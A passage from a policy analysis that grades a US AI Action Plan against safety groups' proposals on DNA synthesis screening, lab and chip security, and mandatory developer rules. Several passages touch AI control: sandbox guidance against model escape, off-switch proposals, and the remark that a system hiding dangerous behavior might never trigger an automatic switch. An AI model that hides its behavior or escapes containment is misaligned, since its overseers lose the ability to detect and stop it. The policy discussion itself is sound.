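| NTI | Research safeguards for biological AI models | None specific to biology | Absent |
| NTI | Lead international efforts on screening | A statement that working with allies will be essential, but no action | Weakened |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Maintain and strengthen the Framework | Required use of screened providers, with enforcement | Adopted |
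| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Customer checks scaled to risk | Customer verification, with no levels of risk | Weakened |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Regular updates to the list of dangerous sequences | None | Absent |

The first action is one of the plan's firmest commitments on subjects that safety organizations raised, and it went beyond a request to preserve existing policy. None of the three submissions had asked the government to stop relying on suppliers' own assurances. The plan also covers institutions with federal funding for any "scientific research", whereas the Framework applied to life sciences funding. Read literally, the plan would apply to a university whose only federal grant was in physics.

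But the tougher approach probably predates the plan. Hopkins points out that the plan's funding and enforcement terms mirror those in Executive Order 14292, which Trump had signed eleven weeks earlier. The White House was largely repeating an earlier commitment. The submissions could have influenced the May order, but many people in both parties already supported screening by then, so there is no need to assume they did.

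None of the three submissions had proposed the plan's data-sharing measure. A provider normally sees only its own orders, so sharing data would help detect a customer who tries another company. Hopkins welcomed the idea and proposed that NIST choose an independent body to run a shared database of suspicious activity. To protect trade secrets, companies would report to the database but could not see each other's orders. Hopkins expected this to need money from Congress. The plan does not mention a database or a budget.

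The action on evaluations doesn't mention biology, so testers may focus on large general-purpose models and miss specialized biological ones. Hopkins argued that language models mainly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, while some biological models could also make the worst possible outcome worse. Evo 2, the largest biological model at the time, was smaller than the leading general models, so a definition of "frontier" based on size would exclude it. Hopkins wanted CAISI to choose which biological models to test based on their training data and abilities as well as their size.

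The plan's section on scientific datasets calls for minimum quality standards for biological data used to train AI and suggests exploring a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands. These actions partly match the Johns Hopkins center's request for better data, but they are meant to speed up science. Hopkins warned that data on potential pandemic pathogens could be used to train a more dangerous model, and said the sequencing program should exclude those pathogens or at least secure their data.

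### The gap left by federal funding

The plan placed no screening duty on companies whose customers have no federal funding, so these companies could still fill orders from private laboratories and individuals without screening them. This omission is serious because a person planning an attack has no reason to seek federal funding.

A funding condition can still lead to screening of orders it doesn't cover, because a company that sells to universities may find it simpler to screen everyone than to run two systems. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), published the same month as the plan, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued for applying the condition to entire institutions and to all federal research funding related to synthesis, so that screening would spread through the market quickly. It also wanted Congress to write the requirement into law,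 because a new administration could otherwise reverse it and companies would have less reason to invest.

The plan does not propose a law requiring every seller of synthetic DNA to screen orders. That requirement would have been harder to impose than a grant condition because it would probably have needed Congress to act. It would also have applied to private companies, though to DNA makers rather than AI developers.

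### The policy of November 2026

The August 2025 deadline passed without a revised Framework. NIST began monthly tests of screening that month. It sends partner organizations sets of 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are known to be dangerous, 200 are known to be safe, and 600 have no fixed answer. Providers can obtain a set, mark each sequence as "flag" or "no flag", and have the results scored. According to NIST, as of July 2026 the median provider flagged about 97% of the dangerous sequences, just above the pass mark of 95%.

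These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the industry screens orders. Companies choose whether to take part, and those with poor screening have little reason to volunteer. The tests also measure only whether a company recognizes a sequence, not what it does next. When NIST placed its own orders that warranted further review, providers asked follow-up questions about most of them, but did not all handle the orders the same way.

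In July 2026 the White House issued a separate policy on high-risk life sciences research, which calls for monitoring dangers from AI (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The replacement for the Framework, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary published a week later.

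The new policy keeps the basic method of 2024, a condition on federal life sciences funding, but changes how the government checks compliance:

| | 2024 Framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | The supplier's own attestation | Screening by a service that NIST has verified |
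| Benchtop machines | Checks on who buys the machine | Also, the machine must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Verified screeners also report them directly to federal authorities |

The health department will keep a public list of "Adherent Suppliers", according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary for research institutions. These suppliers must verify their customers and keep screening records for at least eight years. NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and run its own tests of screeners and suppliers.

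An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also falls under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. These penalties provide the enforcement that the plan promised and give universities a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

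The policy applies only to life sciences funding, while the plan covered all federal research funding. This may make little practical difference, since few researchers outside the life sciences order synthetic DNA. NTI asked for updates every two years, but the policy calls for a review at least every four.

Three experts quoted in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese-language account of a report in *Science*, gave the policy a qualified welcome. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought it would make misuse harder but found some important wording vague, and hoped companies would extend the checks to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States and covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to offer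 trade-ins or buybacks for the many machines already in use. Gronvall also considered screening only one tool among many, and wanted more resources for vaccine development and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

Another weakness is that the whole system depends on NIST, whose duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy warned that the agency has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The government is phasing in the requirements over 340 days, and the deadlines for buyers had not arrived by the end of November 2026. Even if NIST keeps to the schedule, the plan's first action will take full effect about 27 months after the plan's publication.

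Progress on data sharing is harder to see. Under the new policy, screeners and suppliers send reports to the government, so an agency such as the FBI could notice the same customer in reports from several companies. That would achieve part of what the White House intended in the plan. But a report to the FBI doesn't by itself warn other companies, and it is unclear whether OSTP ever convened the companies to develop a mechanism for sharing data among themselves.

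### Bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 on January 29, 2026, a bill that would close the funding gap. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026)). The bill would direct the commerce secretary to require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a summary by a bill-tracking service, lists audits, civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations, and a duty to support methods of detecting suspicious orders across companies while protecting privacy. That duty would put the plan's data-sharing idea into law.

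Both Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Johns Hopkins center supported the Senate bill. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, along with Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA companies (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The DNA companies' support is more significant than the AI executives', because the mandate would apply to their own industry. But the DNA companies also stand to gain, since a market-wide rule would stop competitors from saving money by not screening.

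Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum behind screening policy to an unusual mix of industry support and bipartisan concern about national security. American rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell in the United States. Hopkins sees this as a more likely route than diplomacy, but lists obstacles including gridlock in Congress and the risk that companies could gain too much influence over the rules that govern them.

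The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills into a law that covers every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, with binding rules within a year and a review every two years. Congress had passed neither bill by mid-November 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI is now aiming for a law early in the next Congress.

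## Security of frontier labs and of advanced chips

Commenters wanted better security for model weights and controls that keep advanced chips out of rival countries. The plan has passages on both, but most of its security measures protect government systems and critical infrastructure, not the companies that build frontier models. It also does not address whether Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China, the most disputed chip question of mid-2025.

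### How stolen weights undermine chip controls

Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued several rounds of rules to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). A developer without enough of these chips cannot train the largest models, but a rival who steals a trained model's weights gets much of the benefit without the chips. Anthropic told OSTP that export controls make American models doubly attractive to thieves, because the models are valuable in themselves and also contain the results of computing power that some countries cannot buy.

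Suppose an American company trains a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Anthropic put the cost of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, or roughly $23,500 each, so the company's chips would cost almost $1.2 billion. At two bytes per weight, the finished model is a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold the model. A rival who copied the file could run it on about $600,000 worth of chips, and 25 chips are much easier to smuggle than 50,000.

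Laboratory security stops rivals from getting a model cheaply, but if a rival did steal one, chip controls would still limit how much it could do with the model. Twenty-five chips can serve only a limited number of users, and a government that wanted thousands of AI agents to search for software flaws at the same time would need far more. The stolen model would also become outdated, and the rival would need a large cluster or another theft to replace it.

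Neither measure helps if a developer publishes the weights. Anthropic asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights". FLI wanted NIST to decide which models were too dangerous to share, based on their potential to help with cyberattacks or terrorism and on assessments by the intelligence agencies. Van Beek insisted on no exception for open-source models.

The plan contains no controls on model weights. The White House encourages open models and leaves the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed this in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* and called open models a national security imperative. Someone who agrees could argue that getting the world to build on American models matters more than denying them to China. That argument is harder to accept for a model that could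 help make a biological weapon, the kind FLI had in mind.

### Anthropic's eight proposals

Anthropic made the most detailed proposals on laboratory security. It wanted frontier labs and the intelligence agencies to exchange warnings through channels like those of an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). An ISAC lets organizations in one sector, such as banking, warn each other about attacks so that they can prepare. Anthropic's version would also carry reports of misuse of AI models, especially by foreign actors.

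Some of this information would be classified, so Anthropic also asked for faster security clearances for people in the industry. An intelligence agency may know that foreign spies are targeting a lab, but if nobody at the lab has a clearance, the agency can't explain how it knows.

Another request was for standards on confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or traveling over a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data before using it, and someone who controls the machine can copy it then. Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor. This matters for model weights, which must be in memory whenever the model is running.

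| Anthropic's request | Counterpart in the plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Classified and unclassified channels for threat intelligence between labs and intelligence agencies | An information-sharing center for critical infrastructure | Redirected |
| Joint monitoring of adversaries' AI by labs, US intelligence agencies and their Five Eyes partners | Cooperation among federal bodies, with no mention of labs or allies | Weakened |
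| Make adversaries' AI development a top intelligence priority | "Prioritize" intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Adopted |
| Faster security clearances for industry professionals | None | Absent |
| NIST cyber and physical security standards for AI training and inference clusters | Standards for high-security data centers for military and intelligence use | Redirected |
| NIST standards for confidential computing | None | Absent |
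| Procurement requirements that reward better security | None | Absent |
| A study of the security and control that highly agentic models may need | None | Absent |

(The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. Inference means running a trained model.)

The plan adopted one of the eight requests, weakened one, redirected two and left out four. The adopted request would do the least to change security inside a lab, because it concerns what American agencies learn about foreign projects. Anthropic's July statement that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission is not true of lab and chip security.

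The plan's information-sharing center, the AI-ISAC, closely resembles what Anthropic requested, and a frontier lab might be able to join. But the White House wanted it to share information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", and the surrounding passage is about infrastructure operators who expose themselves to new attacks by adopting AI tools. One such attack is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. The center would therefore be more useful to a power company worried about the AI in its control room than to a lab worried about spies.

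Labs' place in this system was still unsettled a year later. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a report that called for the government to give AI that status and make CISA the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. The designation would give the industry access to a range of federal services and tools. It would also make it much easier to argue that a center for critical infrastructure should serve frontier labs.

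The data center standards are a clearer case of redirection. The White House wanted these facilities to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", the level of protection many people want for frontier labs. But the heading limits the action to data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon might run a model in a highly secure facility while the developer keeps a copy of the same weights in an ordinary one, and a thief would target the less secure copy. The secure facility would still protect the government's secrets, which was the stated purpose.

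The standards could still spread to the private sector. The plan calls for industry to help write them, and a company that builds a data center for the Pentagon could apply the same methods to its own clusters, although the plan doesn't require this or offer any incentive for it.

The plan lists the action on foreign AI projects under the heading "Enable AI Adoption", after an action on comparing how quickly American and foreign security agencies adopt AI. Anthropic had wanted the intelligence for strategic warning and to support export controls, whereas the heading suggests that the White House was at least partly concerned with keeping up with other countries. The agencies would collect similar information for either purpose. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had also asked for better intelligence on foreign frontier AI, as part of its proposals on deterrence, so the plan adopted that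 request too.

The plan includes no procurement incentive for security, even though it uses government purchasing to influence developers in another area. It requires developers that sell language models to the government to keep them free of ideological bias. Adding a security condition to the same contracts would have been legally simple, since an agency can choose to buy only from companies that protect their model weights.

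DARPA's research program on AI control overlaps with the study of highly agentic models that Anthropic wanted. But the plan describes it as a technology development program and does not specify what precautions a lab should take before giving such a model access to the lab's computers.

### The plan's action on private developers

The plan has one action aimed directly at securing private AI developers, under the heading "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations". The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CAISI and intelligence agencies are to "collaborate with leading American AI developers" to help the private sector protect its innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats.

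This action is broad enough to cover several of the requests that have no specific counterpart in the plan. The NSA could cite it when briefing a lab on foreign hackers, sponsoring security clearances or testing a lab's defenses. Naming insider threats is also useful, because an employee with access to the weights may be able to copy them without breaking in. But agencies could satisfy the action with a few meetings. It includes no standard for labs to meet and no way to tell whether their security has improved.

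Collaboration also does little about the problem IFP described in its submission, that a company that spends enough to keep out state hackers may fall behind its competitors. Free advice from the NSA would make it cheaper to work out what to do, but the company would still have to pay for the extra equipment and accept slower work, and its competitors could decline to do the same. The R Street Institute's review of the plan's cybersecurity measures covers the AI-ISAC and several others but not this action.

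Americans for Responsible Innovation called labs' defenses "woefully inadequate", citing a 2024 letter by two OpenAI whistleblowers, and asked that the NSA, the FBI and CISA provide tools and expertise. The plan adopted a weaker version of this request, promising only collaboration.

The group also wanted the intelligence agencies to offer labs regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break in and report how they did it. The tests would show whether a lab's defenses work in practice, which a written standard cannot do, and the agencies would help fix any weaknesses they found. A lab could refuse the tests, but would then be ineligible for defense contracts and other sensitive government work. Labs that leased federal land for their data centers would have to take part.

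The plan does not include penetration tests of labs. The White House offered developers federal land for data centers, with security conditions that require the equipment in and around the buildings to be free of technology from foreign adversaries. This reduces the risk of a hidden backdoor in a router but does not address stolen passwords or bribed employees.

FLI proposed that AI companies get privileged access to the power grid only if they took verifiable measures against foreign theft. BIS would set the requirements and the Energy Department would enforce them. This could be an effective incentive because frontier developers urgently need power. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would require about five gigawatts by 2027.

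But Van Beek's argument for the proposal is muddled. Much of it is about hackers compromising AI systems that help run the grid, which is a different problem from hackers stealing weights from a company that uses a lot of electricity. Van Beek also doesn't define privileged access. The White House left the proposal out of the plan. It wanted to connect new power sources "as quickly as possible" and didn't set security conditions for the AI companies that use the electricity.

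### What commenters wanted for chips

Smugglers can buy chips in a country where sales are allowed and ship them on to China. Location verification would make this easier to detect. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of it, and therefore outside mainland China. The chip would sign its response with a secret key so that another machine could not respond in its place.

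The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wanted to make this technology mandatory for advanced AI chips. It also asked for stronger enforcement and a licensing and notification system for all export-controlled chips.

FLI wanted to require a BIS license for large clusters running the most dangerous models. Authorized servers would renew the license regularly, and a chip would disable itself if the renewal did not arrive or if it detected that it was outside its approved area. Tamper-resistant parts would prevent owners from removing the mechanism. Van Beek compared this to a dead man's switch, which acts when someone stops sending a signal.

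This would reveal smuggling and soon make stolen chips useless. However, attackers who took over the licensing servers, or knocked them offline for long enough, might be able to shut down American data centers. Foreign governments might also not want to depend on chips that Washington could switch off, which would hinder the plan's aim of exporting American AI to allies. These drawbacks are much smaller for a requirement to report location.

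Anthropic concentrated on the existing export rules. The "diffusion rule", which Biden's Commerce Department issued in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers and limited chip sales to most of them. Buyers in the middle tier could order fewer than 1,700 H100s without review, and those orders did not count toward their country's limit. Anthropic considered this a smuggling risk because a buyer could build a large cluster through several $40 million orders. It wanted a lower threshold but left the exact number to the committee of agencies that reviews buyers.

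Anthropic also wanted high-risk countries to sign agreements with the United States before they could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. The agreements would require them to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic also asked for more money for enforcement at BIS, and for controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2024 for sale to China.

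Location checks cannot stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country's data center over the internet. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud services. It also wanted cloud companies to check their customers more carefully, and proposed keeping the diffusion rule and giving countries that enforced such checks better access to chips.

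### What the plan adopted on chips

| Source of the request | Request | Counterpart in the plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Mandatory location verification | "Explore" the use of location verification | Weakened |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Stronger enforcement | A new enforcement effort with intelligence officials | Adopted |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | A licensing and notification system | None | Absent |
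| FLI | Licenses that disable chips if not renewed | None | Absent |
| FLI | Required geolocation in chips that run the most dangerous models | "Explore" the use of location verification | Weakened |
| Anthropic | Controls on the H20 | None | Absent |
| Anthropic | A lower threshold for orders without a license | None | Absent |
| Anthropic | Anti-smuggling agreements with high-risk countries | Diplomacy to persuade allies to adopt American controls | Weakened |
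| Anthropic | More enforcement money for BIS | A new enforcement effort with no stated funding | Weakened |
| Anthropic and FLI | Export restrictions on some model weights | None | Absent |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Export controls on remote access to chips | None | Absent |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Keep and strengthen the diffusion rule | None | Absent |

The request for a lower threshold was out of date by July because the administration had announced in May that it would rescind the diffusion rule, which set the threshold.

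The Commerce Department, OSTP and the National Security Council are to work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing" location verification features. The stated purpose is to ensure that chips are not in "countries of concern". The agencies could meet this instruction by discussing the features and deciding against using them.

The plan is more specific about enforcement. Commerce is to work with intelligence officials to find where smugglers are diverting chips, and could then carry out more end-use checks there, in which an official confirms that the buyer still has the chips and is using them as promised. The plan gives particular attention to high-risk countries where BIS has no export control officer. It does not provide for more officers, so Anthropic's request for funding counts as weakened.

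The plan also includes new export controls on the subsystems of chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies already restricted sales of the major machines but not of many of their components, so a Chinese company could buy those and try to build the machines itself. None of the proposals described here specifically asked for these controls, though Anthropic had called controls on chipmaking tools critical. If the controls work, they will limit how many chips China can make, and Chinese companies will have more reason to want American ones.

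The administration began requiring licenses for H20 exports in April 2025, a month after Anthropic asked for controls, but reversed course in July, shortly before publishing the plan. The plan nevertheless describes denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". Anthropic quoted this passage approvingly in its July statement and argued that selling the H20 contradicted it.

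Anthropic's technical argument was about memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from its memory. A language model has to read its weights again and again to produce an answer, so bandwidth limits how quickly it can write. Newer "reasoning" models write at length before answering, and do better with more computing power for this. Anthropic acknowledged that the Chinese company Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20. But it said Huawei could not make enough of them, and that no Chinese chip matched the H20's bandwidth.

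These qualities would also make the H20 well suited to running stolen weights, because the thief would not need to train the model. Selling such chips to China therefore makes lab security more important.

The main argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China was that Chinese companies with access to them would have less reason to help Huawei improve. Anthropic replied that the Chinese government would pursue self-reliance whatever the United States sold. Events in 2026 provided some support for this prediction. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Chinese developers with fewer chips would be weaker competitors.

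### The information-sharing center and lab security since the plan

The AI-ISAC was slow to take shape. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, noted that it would be the first such center not tied to a specific sector. This creates overlap, because a bank with a compromised AI system might already report the problem to the financial sector's center. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the technology industry's center, welcomed the attention to information sharing but wanted the government to use existing centers.

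In February 2026 a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, described the AI-ISAC as "a pre-decisional memo" with several options still under consideration. Andersen knew of no launch date and wanted to avoid duplicating private-sector work, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). It is unclear whether DHS has opened the center since then.

In June, Trump ordered the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, with voluntary participation by the AI industry and infrastructure operators. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and helps distribute fixes. This is valuable when AI can find flaws quickly, but it differs from warning labs about people who want to steal their models.

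The order also made it federal policy to protect American "intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". None of its instructions to agencies requires labs to secure their weights. The closest provision calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections for the government's copies of models that developers share with it before release.

In October, federal agencies led by CISA and the NSA issued guidance urging frontier developers to strengthen their sandboxes, the isolated environments in which they test models. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the government's most detailed guidance on securing them. The guidance is voluntary, and much of it is about preventing models from escaping.

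The guidance therefore covers part of what Anthropic wanted the government to study in 2025, the precautions needed for highly agentic models. Containing a model and preventing theft of its weights require some of the same measures, such as strict limits on network connections, but a sandbox used for tests does not protect copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House Accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Outside auditors might find weaknesses in a lab's security, depending on what the companies let them examine.

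It had meanwhile become less clear who was responsible for security. The new White House AI task force promised to protect Americans from the technology's cyber risks, but CISA was absent from public discussions of the task force's work. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The plan had put DHS, CISA's parent department, in charge of the AI-ISAC.

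On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which drew on a Reuters story. The government was still discussing a basic problem that an information-sharing center should help solve. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection for sharing information about threats, was also close to expiring. Without that protection, a company's lawyers might advise it not to report an attack.

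Progress on the data center standards is hard to judge from outside. The agencies responsible include the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which may have reason not to publish detailed requirements for their most secure buildings.

### Chip sales to China and the response in Congress

On December 8, 2025, Trump went beyond the H20 by announcing that Nvidia could sell approved customers in China the H200, which has several times the H20's raw computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect in January 2026, when it began reviewing applications to export such chips case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. The change also covered AMD's MI325X and similar chips, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

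The rule sets limits on computing performance and memory bandwidth that exclude Nvidia's more powerful chips. Exporters must also meet conditions including third-party testing and customer checks. They can sell at most half as much of a product in China as they sell to American customers. The chips would presumably face a 25% tariff on entering the United States for testing, so the government would earn money from the trade.

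The volume limit still allows large sales. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by a data center services company, estimated that China could buy up to 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, twice what its own industry could produce in 2026. The estimate is rough, but it shows how much a licensing decision can matter compared with enforcement against smuggling. Location verification would not affect these sales, because the chips would be where the government had allowed them to go.

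Few chips seem to have reached China, at least in the first half of 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia obtained a license for a small number of H200s in February, but did not know whether Beijing would let them in and included no data center revenue from China in its sales forecast. A few months later, *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China*, an article on the financial website Blockport, reported that the US had approved licenses but deliveries were on hold because China had banned the chips' deployment. By then, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips.

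China's refusal fits Anthropic's prediction that American sales would not distract Beijing from building its own chip industry. It also means the harm Anthropic feared from the sales had largely not occurred by then, but only because of a decision Beijing could reverse.

Some members of Congress wanted more control over chip exports than the administration had exercised. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (January 2026). The bill would give the government a firmer legal basis for controlling the rental of chips to Chinese companies, as Americans for Responsible Innovation had wanted. The large majority shows support in both parties, but the bill still needed approval from the Senate and the president.

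A second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, was advancing in early 2026 and would give Congress more oversight of chip sales to China. It responds to the president's ability to loosen the controls without asking Congress, a problem the plan does not address.

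## Mandatory rules that the plan left out

Commenters who requested research, tests and better security mostly wanted the government to act, and left developers free to decline. Some commenters also wanted legal duties for developers, but the plan adopted none of these. Three states have since enacted similar duties, and six companies have voluntarily accepted others.

### Limits on what developers could build

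The Future of Life Institute made one of the most restrictive proposals, a government moratorium on companies developing future systems "with the potential to escape human control", including ones that can improve or copy themselves. The pause would give researchers time to develop safeguards, and officials time to write rules, before companies deployed such systems widely. To show that companies were working toward such systems, Van Beek quoted the website of Reflection AI, a startup whose stated goal is to build "superintelligent autonomous systems".

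Van Beek calls the moratorium targeted but leaves out details that a rule would need: a test for deciding which systems might escape, an agency to apply it, and a condition for ending the pause. Self-improvement is especially hard to define because developers use their current models to help write code for the next ones. A broad definition could stop this ordinary work, and a narrow one might stop nothing. Van Beek also doesn't explain how a moratorium on American companies would slow Chinese ones, which is probably the first objection this administration would have raised.

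FLI asked for federal regulations requiring developers of large models to build in an off-switch that automatically halts a system when it behaves dangerously. Only a person could restart the system, and developers would have to test the switch regularly in different scenarios. For the most capable and autonomous systems, FLI wanted a dead man's switch like the one it proposed for chips.

An ordinary automatic switch works only if it detects dangerous behavior, so a system that hid its behavior might never trigger it. A dead man's switch avoids this problem because the system needs continuing permission to run, but a lost connection could shut the system down, as with the chips. Neither switch would stop a copy of the model on someone else's computer if that person had removed the switch.

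FLI also wanted to ban AI with superhuman powers of persuasion. Van Beek cited a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI would gain such powers well before it surpassed people in general intelligence. Under FLI's proposal, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive practices, would first investigate suspect models, using its legal power to demand information from companies. The administration would ask Congress to let the FTC penalize developers, and the government would ultimately ban the models.

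This proposal also needs a definition of superhuman persuasion. A model could use the same skill to scam people or to help them quit smoking, and Van Beek doesn't say how regulators would measure when that skill had become superhuman.

ControlAI's proposal would have constrained developers at least as much as these rules, because frontier companies would have needed a license from a regulator.

### Duties to report and accept inspection

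Other proposals would have required companies to tell the government more without restricting what they built. Under FLI's proposed incident reporting rule, NIST would list the security incidents that companies must always report, such as unauthorized access to an AI system or its training data, exploitable flaws in a model, and cyber threats that AI had created or amplified. Companies would have 72 hours to report a critical incident through an online portal. They would have to describe what happened, which systems it affected, the possible consequences, and their response.

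NIST was an odd choice to administer the proposed rules, because it mostly writes voluntary standards and cannot fine companies for ignoring them. Van Beek calls the rules both "guidelines" and requirements, but they would probably have needed a new law or a regulator's help to be binding.

A reporting rule also depends on the company recognizing an incident and reporting it honestly. FLI's proposed whistleblower program would have given the government another source of information. A working group would plan the program with Congress. Employees could use a secure platform to report negligence or signs that a company was losing control of its AI. They could remain anonymous, and the law would protect them from retaliation.

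Under "deterrence," the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked for stronger reporting requirements so that the government could see new capabilities and risks as they emerged. Biden's 2023 order had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training, security and safety tests. Trump had revoked that order less than two months before the Action Fund wrote, which made a request for reporting by American companies harder to grant.

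An audit provides stronger evidence than a report, because outsiders check the company's claims. The Center for AI Policy called its proposed national security audits the top priority for the administration's AI policy. The audits would help security agencies understand the threats and verify the security of leading American systems. The center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued in its press release that AI would soon direct weapons, the energy grid and communications, so a serious failure could disrupt essential services across the country. The center also wanted the government to insist that frontier developers take part in emergency response planning.

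### Duties with conditions

A commenter who expected resistance to mandates could propose one that applied only later, or only to some companies. METR asked the administration to prepare for three possible requirements. Developers might have to report training runs and deployments above a certain scale, accept outside oversight of their public safety plans above a certain scale, and strengthen security and internal controls above a certain level of capability.

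A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, so a threshold based on computing power would let the government require a report in advance. Capability is a better guide to danger, especially as developers learn to get more from the same computing power, but a developer can't be sure what a model can do until it has tested it.

Anthropic, too, supported compulsory testing only if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks. It didn't say how much evidence would be enough, who would decide, or whether the worrying results from its own model's biological tests met the condition.

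Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that federal contractors developing state-of-the-art models be required to demonstrate robust safeguards against their models helping anyone make biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. The main advantage was speed, because the administration could impose the rule through its existing contracting powers. A developer could avoid the rule by not selling to the government, but it would lose a large customer.

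The group suggested the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, as one way to check compliance. It uses multiple-choice questions to estimate how much dangerous knowledge a model has. The test would be a useful start, but a model can have a lot of this knowledge and still have safeguards that reliably stop it from helping an attacker.

### What the plan contains nearby

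The plan has passages on several of the same subjects, but almost all of them concern government work or voluntary cooperation:

| Proposal | Closest passage in the plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's moratorium | None | Absent |
| FLI's required off-switch | Research on AI control | Absent |
| FLI's ban on superhuman persuasion | None | Absent |
| FLI's whistleblower program | None | Absent |
| FLI's 72-hour incident reporting | Encouragement to share information about AI vulnerabilities | Absent |
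| ControlAI's licensing regulator | None | Absent |
| Center for AI Policy's mandatory audits | Voluntary evaluations by CAISI | Absent |
| Center for AI Policy's required emergency planning | Work with industry on incident response standards | Absent |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund's reporting requirements | None | Absent |
| METR's preparation for future duties | A sentence on monitoring "unforeseen risks" | Absent |
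| Anthropic's required testing if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary evaluations by CAISI | Absent |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's weapons safeguards for contractors | A contract condition about ideological bias | Redirected |

The White House plan's incident response measures are meant to limit damage to critical services when an AI system fails. NIST is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that response teams have suitable standards and equipment. CISA is to update its playbooks for cyber incidents and require agencies' security chiefs to consult their AI chiefs. Defense, homeland security and intelligence officials are to "encourage" the responsible sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities.

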